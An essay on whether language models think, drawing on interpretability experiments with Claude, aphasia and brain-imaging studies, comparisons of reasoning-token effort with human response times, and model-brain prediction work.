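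Identifying every part of a model is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work and on describing models at other levels. One reason is that newer models do more of their work without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in the chain of thought.

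### Representations, rules and plans

These experiments bear most directly on theories that require a thinker to have internal representations. The "Texas" features are active when the prompt involves Texas, and the model uses them to choose a capital. Such features can also be wrong, as when researchers made Claude treat Dallas as a city in California. Much the same evidence supports calling the activity in a fly's compass a representation of its heading.

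Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent part of the circuit were active in all three. So these features don't stand for particular words. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection that the "Texas" features stand for the word and not the place. Anthropic's summary of the research describes a shared space in which "thinking can happen" before Claude translates the result into a language. That goes beyond the experiments, which show shared concepts but don't settle whether using them is thinking. The experiments also don't answer philosophers who say that concepts learned from text can't be about the world.

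The next question is whether the steps between representations are inferences or only associations, as Gottlieb and colleagues argued. "Dallas" could make a model produce "Texas" by association, just as it might make a person think of Texas. The experiment with opposites is harder to explain this way, because Lindsey and colleagues could change each part of the problem separately:

- When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the right language.
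- When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot".
- When they replaced the features for the language, it gave the same answer in another language.

The model seems to represent an operation separately from the thing it applies to, and to combine the two. We would expect this if the model followed a procedure that works the same way for any subject, and some accounts of reasoning require only that. It doesn't show that the model takes its premises to justify its conclusion, as Boghossian's account requires.

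Older theories of the mind required more structure. Keller and Eisenmann quote Newell and Simon's claim that a system that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. A language model has no explicit symbols, only lists of numbers, and nobody designed it to manipulate symbols, but it could have learned something equivalent. A common test is systematicity. Millière and Buckner give the example that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". To pass, a system has to track who loves whom, not just notice that both names are present. The opposites experiment doesn't test this, since it involves only one operation and one word. The Othello model comes closer, because it has to track which player owns which square.

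The way Claude adds numbers is weaker evidence that it follows rules. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, while Claude's combination of a rough estimate and a table of last digits might fail on long ones. But people also memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and a procedure that uses a memorised fact can still be reasoning. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is also evidence against Claude working purely by rules. Claude seems to use a mixture of general steps and memorised connections, so a theory that allows only one of these would misdescribe it.

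The rhyme experiment shows a state inside Claude that represents a future word and shapes the words leading up to it. That meets a modest definition of a plan. The experiment doesn't show that Claude compared several plans and chose the best, which is closer to what people mean when they say someone planned a holiday.

Some theories of thinking also require information to be available for many purposes at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that models have a small set of representations they can put into words, control and use in flexible reasoning, while a much larger amount of processing goes on automatically. They compare this to access consciousness and take no position on whether models have experiences. If the result holds up, it supports Masley's claim that current models can have the kind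 of access that thinking may require.

### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

In 2025, Chalmers proposed a more ambitious use of these methods, which he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers would work out what a system believes, wants and intends, rather than list which concepts are active. Ideally, they would log these states as they change. For the carrot poem, they might record that Claude had the goal of ending the line with "rabbit".

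A model with a "Texas" feature might believe that Dallas is in Texas, or it might be writing a story in which Dallas is somewhere else. Researchers have therefore looked for an internal sign that a model takes a statement to be true. They train a probe on the model's internal values for sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled true or false, and then test it on new sentences. In the results that Friedman and Duede review, an early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not", so it hadn't detected truth in general. Later studies of larger models had more success, and in some of them researchers could make a model treat a true statement as false by changing its internal values.

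Friedman and Duede argue that such findings can't establish what a model believes unless researchers also study its behaviour in many situations. Experts widely believe most of the true sentences in a test, so a probe for truth might be detecting expert opinion instead. Even a perfect probe might not distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts depends on the practical stakes. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the person or model does.

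Friedman and Duede make a similar point about the rhymes. The philosopher Iwan Williams thinks planned words have some features of intentions, such as being about something that comes later. He doubts that they involve real commitment, because a rhyme the model doesn't choose can still affect how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people who make plans also keep a Plan B in mind and act in ways that leave it open. One can't tell from the internal state alone whether it is a half-hearted intention or a sensible one with a fallback.

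Biologists have had the same problem with animals. Friedman and Duede describe work on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers first applied electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after observing fish hunting that such signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce much more localised ones. When they tried localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

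The objection is a good one against inferring a belief directly from a probe, but it is weaker against the best circuit experiments, which already include behaviour. Researchers call the features "Texas" partly because changing them changes which capital Claude names, and the addition features had their expected effect in a journal citation as well as a plain sum. But these experiments lack variety. Behaviour alone, on the other hand, doesn't show how a model reached its answer, since a model that had memorised the answer about Dallas and one that worked it out would both write "Austin".

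Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many practical questions by studying behaviour and setting aside whether models have mental states, though they don't reject work on internals. That may be sensible for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, but finding out whether the model literally believes something requires both behavioural and internal evidence. For example, researchers could raise the penalty for a wrong answer and check whether this changes the model's internal sign of truth or only what it writes. If only the writing changed, the internal state would look more like a belief than like an acceptance.

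### Mind-like abilities from a mechanism

Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, draws a broader conclusion from language models. Most scientists believe that the mind is physical, but until recently they had almost no idea how a physical mechanism could produce open-ended conversation or general reasoning. In 1637, Descartes wrote that no machine could arrange its words to suit whatever people said to it. Noam Chomsky thought that science had made no progress in explaining this ability since Descartes, and might never explain it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was similarly pessimistic about explaining general reasoning, because what someone concludes can depend on anything else they know.

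Sripada calls language models an existence proof that a mechanism can produce open-ended language suited to its context. Sripada acknowledges that people can build such a mechanism without understanding it, and the human brain may produce language differently. But researchers can inspect a working model, damage parts of it and retrain it. The experiments on Dallas and the rhymes are early examples of what they can learn that way.

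Descartes took apt conversation to be a reliable sign of a mind because he was sure that no mechanism could produce it. Language models do produce it, so a critic who denies that they think can no longer argue as he did. This doesn't by itself show that models think, since the critic can say that it only shows how much language is possible without thought.

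## How the process compares with human thinking

Neuroscience gives that critic some support, because language and thought are separable in people. Human thinking differs from what a language model does in several other ways too, some more fundamental than others. In a difference of degree, people and models both have something, but in different amounts. Developers could use existing methods to reverse a difference that comes from a design choice. A difference of kind would remain however large or capable the models became.

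### Language and thought in the brain

A stroke can destroy most of a person's language, a loss called aphasia. Someone with severe aphasia may be unable to form or follow a sentence. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies in which such people solved arithmetic problems, made plans, worked out causes and judged what somebody else believed. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language*, people with aphasia can still play chess or manage the family's finances.

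Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences are mostly on the left side, and they are active whether the person is reading, listening or speaking. When the same person does mathematics or reads computer code, these areas show almost no activity and others become active.

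In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logical reasoning in two people with severe aphasia, who did no better than chance on tests of understanding sentences. They had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. For example, a rule that turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7 should turn 6, 8 into 8, 6, 8. The two did as well as people without brain damage, and could explain the rules with gestures or sketches. They also did 30 puzzles that involved completing a visual pattern; one solved 25 and the other 26.

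Kean and colleagues then had healthy adults judge arguments in a brain scanner. Reading the arguments would itself activate the language areas, so they compared easy arguments with hard ones in similar words. An easy one might be "If it's raining, the bus is late; it's raining; so the bus is late", and a hard one "If it's raining, the bus is late; the bus isn't late; so it isn't raining". The harder logic produced little or no extra activity in the language areas.

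Both patients had used language for more than forty years before their injuries, so the results don't show that anyone could learn to reason this well without it. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children who grow up with little or no language and still learn mathematics and causal reasoning, though some of their reasoning develops late. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) cites another criticism, from Murphy and Woolnough, who think this research relies too heavily on which brain areas are active in a scanner. The philosopher Guy Dove said in The New York Times (2024) that language can enhance thought even if thought doesn't require it, since people who think about democracy may rehearse conversations about it. That seems right and is compatible with everything the patients could do. Watumull's stronger view in *Language Is a “Quite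 Useless” Tool*, that language creates thoughts, is harder to reconcile with the patients' abilities.

### What this implies for a system trained on text

The finding that the human brain handles language and thought in different areas doesn't show that language models can't think, because a model trained on text doesn't have to work like the brain's language areas. Text records a great deal of human reasoning, including proofs, plans and arguments, and a network may have to learn more than grammar to predict the next line of a proof. The features for "opposite" that Claude used in three languages suggest that some of what models learn isn't tied to particular words. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the neuroscientist Andrea Gregor de Varda suggests something similar about reasoning models. The reasoning they write out often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so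 de Varda thinks the actual computation is probably non-linguistic, as it is in people.

Fluent language is also poor evidence of reasoning, in a person or a model. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who have intellectual disabilities but speak almost as well as anyone else. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to solve problems but keep their language. A model's reasoning therefore has to be tested separately from its fluency.

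The philosophical paper *Language and Thought* (2025) also argues that if models reason well with the help of sentences, then language is a useful medium for reasoning, whether or not human brains mainly use it. A sentence leaves out most of the detail of a situation, which makes it easier to draw conclusions from. Developers can also train models on images and sound, so how much a model depends on language is largely a design choice.

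### Tokens and seconds

If a reasoning model works through problems in anything like the way people do, it should do more work on the problems that people find harder. De Varda and colleagues tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and models the same problems, which were of seven types, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They measured people's response times, but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because a model's response time depends mostly on its hardware.

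*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used correlated with human response times. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Across the seven types, it was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

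The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points. The first figure means that differences in human times account for about a third of the variation in tokens (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Part of this correlation may come from question length, since long questions take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) addresses this for problems about choosing the best explanation. Question length and human time had a correlation of 0.67, but GPT-OSS-120B still showed a clear relation between tokens and human time after the researchers removed the effect of length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), however, found no general match between people's and models' judgments of made-up words.

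Hu and Wang also review three published objections:

- Vankov and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting and found almost no change in accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains for questions like "2 + 2 = ?". They suspect that it has simply learned to be wordy.
- Yueqing Hu argues that the text may help the model without reflecting the computation behind it.
- Dujmović compares the two systems to a bird and a car. They might behave alike, for instance by taking longer over longer journeys, without moving in the same way.

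Hu and Wang tried to answer the first objection by testing two models at three effort settings. The match with human times stayed the same, but this shows little because the settings hardly changed the length of the chains on arithmetic. Their results on carrying are more informative. Sums that required a carry took people reliably longer only when the numbers were written in digits rather than words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern. General wordiness would not explain that difference.

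The third objection still stands, and de Varda and colleagues largely accept it. They say their finding is about what the problems demand, not which method the solver uses. Almost any step-by-step method takes more steps on harder problems. A laptop and a person both take longer to sort a longer list of names, but we can't tell from that whether the laptop is thinking.

### Knowing when to stop

People decide for themselves when to give up on a problem, whereas a reasoning model stops when it produces an end marker, which it learned to do in training, or when it reaches a limit. Developers also offer effort as an adjustable setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. So more effort improves the answers of at least one newer model, unlike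 the model that Vankov and colleagues tested.

Models and people seem to use extra effort differently, according to Han-yu Wang's reanalysis of de Varda's data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). On the grid puzzles, models wrote somewhat more for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. But the models' chains of thought were about twice as long when the answer was wrong as when it was right, while people took slightly less time on average when they failed. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people who solved it had spent about 27% longer than those who didn't. Some people who failed gave up early, while others worked hard and still got it wrong.

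Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang could compare different models on a puzzle but not one model's successful and failed attempts at it. The pattern was also less clear on problems about relations, such as who is taller than whom. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people tend to quit when they see no progress, while models keep writing. Failed chains on the grid puzzles contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of the same length.

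Models also misjudge effort in simpler ways. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten models on pairs of problems joined into one question. A model should do as much work on a pair as on the two problems separately, but none of the ten did. People also misjudge effort, for example in exams. Models and people differ in degree in how well they judge when to stop, and part of the difference comes from developers, who set the limits and choose what to reward.

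### Predicting brain activity from a model

Another way to compare people with models is to check whether a model's hidden states predict activity in a person's brain. A volunteer reads sentences in a scanner, and researchers run the same sentences through the model. For each small region of the brain, they then fit a formula such as

$$\hat{y}_i = w \cdot h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the list of numbers in the model's hidden state for sentence $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted activity, and $w$ is a set of weights that says how much each number counts. They choose the weights using some of the sentences and test the predictions on the rest. Scans are noisy, so researchers usually divide the resulting correlation by the highest one the noise would allow. If a model reaches 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.4, its score is 75%.

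In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models this way and reported that the best ones scored nearly 100% on some of the data. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and found a simpler explanation for much of this success. Brain signals in a scanner change slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar activity, and the earlier method could fit the weights on one sentence and test them on the next. A predictor that used only information about which sentences were close together did better than the language models. When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring sentences together, using them either for fitting or for testing, the length of a sentence, its position and the meanings of its individual words explained most of the remaining success on the main set of scans.

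Other controls give similar results. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Carina Kauf and colleagues found that the match depends mainly on the meanings of words and much less on sentence structure. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training and found that the match with the brain's language areas rose with the models' grasp of grammar and was less closely related to their reasoning. One would expect this if people do most of their reasoning elsewhere in the brain.

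The predictions do have some value. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a model to pick new sentences that would strongly raise or lower activity in the language areas, and the sentences had those effects.

More recent work goes beyond reading. *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, compared a reasoning model with people who learned to play unfamiliar games in a brain scanner. *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us*, an online summary that seems to describe the same study, reports that there were 32 players and that the reasoning model predicted their brain activity about ten times better than simpler game-playing programs did. The model solved far fewer games without its written reasoning, but the summary attributes the match with brain activity to how the model represents the state of the game, not to its planning. If that is correct, the model and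 the players kept track of similar things but may have decided what to do in quite different ways.

A language model's hidden states can predict brain activity even if the model and the brain work differently, because two systems that respond to the same events both carry information about them. A video of a football match could predict much of the activity in a spectator's brain, since both depend on where the ball is, but the video isn't following the game. A hidden state also contains thousands of numbers, and the fitting procedure can select whichever ones improve the prediction. Evidence of a shared process would be stronger if the model's intermediate results predicted brain activity at the moment a person reached the same results.

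### Time, memory and a body

A model works in separate forward passes and computes nothing between them. If the software stopped after the fiftieth token and resumed a week later, the pause would not affect the rest of the output. A person who leaves a problem for a week will have forgotten some of it and may come back with a new idea. This is a difference in kind, at least for models that run on digital chips, though it isn't obvious why thinking would have to be continuous.

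People can hold only about four separate things in mind at once, according to a widely used estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, and they lose them within seconds unless they keep rehearsing them. A current model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens. Lin describes this text as the model's working memory, but it is also rather like a notebook, because the words don't change. The experiments with filler dots showed that a model can keep track of far less without writing. The same is true of a person with a notebook, so the difference is one of degree.

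Thinking also changes the thinker. A person who works out how to split a restaurant bill will probably do it faster next time, because the connections in her brain have changed. A model's weights don't change while people use it, but that is a design choice. Developers could keep training the model during use, though people would then be using a version that nobody had tested.

Human thought is closely tied to seeing, moving and handling things. Keller and Eisenmann link some of the models' mistakes about transparent bags to the fact that the models have never seen one. Much of this difference is also a design choice, since some models already take in images or control robots. But people and animals perceive and act partly to keep themselves alive. Even with a camera, a model has no body to feed or protect, so this part is a difference in kind.

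People also think when nobody has asked them anything. In a 2010 study, Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert contacted 2,250 adults at random moments and found that their minds were wandering 47% of the time. A model does nothing until some software runs it. But that software can be a timer, or a loop that feeds the model's output back to it all day, so whether a model needs a prompt is a design choice.

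### One sum in a shop

Suppose someone has £100, wants a coat for £59 and shoes for £36, and needs £4 for the bus home. The coat and shoes cost £95, which leaves £5, enough for the bus.

A person reads the question with the brain's language areas and then seems to rely mainly on other areas. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reviews research that locates complicated calculations mostly towards the back of the brain, on both sides. The separation may not be complete, because in one experiment it describes, the structure of a sentence affected how people handled an arithmetic expression, and vice versa. To add 59 and 36, some people carry a 1 as they learned at school, and others add 60 and 36 and subtract 1. Carrying slows people down, so it is probably a real mental step for many of them.

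In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues proposed that people use different systems for rough and exact sums, and that exact sums depend on language. The claim about language now looks doubtful. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites three men who could still calculate after brain damage had left them with hardly any grammar.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this sum inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The combination resembles Dehaene's proposal, though Claude's exact part covers only that one digit. No one has traced how the model would then compare £95 with £100 and take the bus fare into account. A reasoning model might write "100 − 95 = 5" and read the 5 back when it dealt with the fare.

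There is less evidence about the person's process than about the model's. Brain scans show roughly where the work happens but not which number the brain is representing at a given moment, and people's accounts of their own methods aren't always reliable. So we can compare the answers, the effort and some of the typical difficulties, but nobody can yet compare the two processes step by step.

### Must thinking be human-like?

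Many people infer from such differences that models don't think, which follows only if thinking requires something that models lack. We can test most of the proposed requirements by checking whether animals and people meet them.

Thinking can't require language if animals and infants think. Fedorenko and colleagues list crows, elephants, octopuses and infants among those that solve problems without it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes chimpanzees that had learned to use plastic tokens, but had no language training, and could judge relations between relations, such as that two identical cups go with two identical shoes and not with a cup and a shoe. A critic also can't simply require the human format of thought, since nobody has established what that is. *The best game in town* argues that many minds, including those of infants and animals, use a structured code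 that works somewhat like a language, but acknowledges that researchers haven't reached a consensus.

People's inner experience also varies widely. Some people have no mental images, a condition called aphantasia, and can still tell you how many windows their house has. In a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt, 30 students carried a beeper and noted what was in their minds whenever it went off. Inner speech was present in about a quarter of the samples, and some students reported none. The students often reported thinking something definite without any words or pictures. If thinking required mental images or an inner voice, some ordinary people wouldn't count as thinking.

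Habit gives the critic a stronger argument. Psychologists often distinguish quick, automatic processes from slow, deliberate ones, as *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* explains. Someone who drives home by her usual route may say she did it without thinking, although her brain was steering, braking and reading signs. So people don't count everything a brain does skilfully as thinking, and the critic can argue that a model has only habits. But that is a claim about how the model gets its answers. It doesn't follow from the model being unlike a person, and researchers can test it by giving the model problems for which it has no habit.

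Design choices, such as having a model wait for a prompt, are weak grounds for denying that models think. If that wait were the only reason a model didn't think, someone could make it think by adding a timer that sends it prompts.

A living body with needs is harder to dismiss as a requirement for thinking. Every animal and person that thinks has one, so comparing them can't show whether thinking requires it. But a feature shared by all known cases may still be unnecessary. Until Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine in the 1640s, only living things could carry a 1 in addition, yet carrying doesn't require life. A critic who believes that thinking is different has to explain what the body contributes. One answer is that only living things are conscious, as Seth suspects, but this helps the critic only if thinking requires consciousness.
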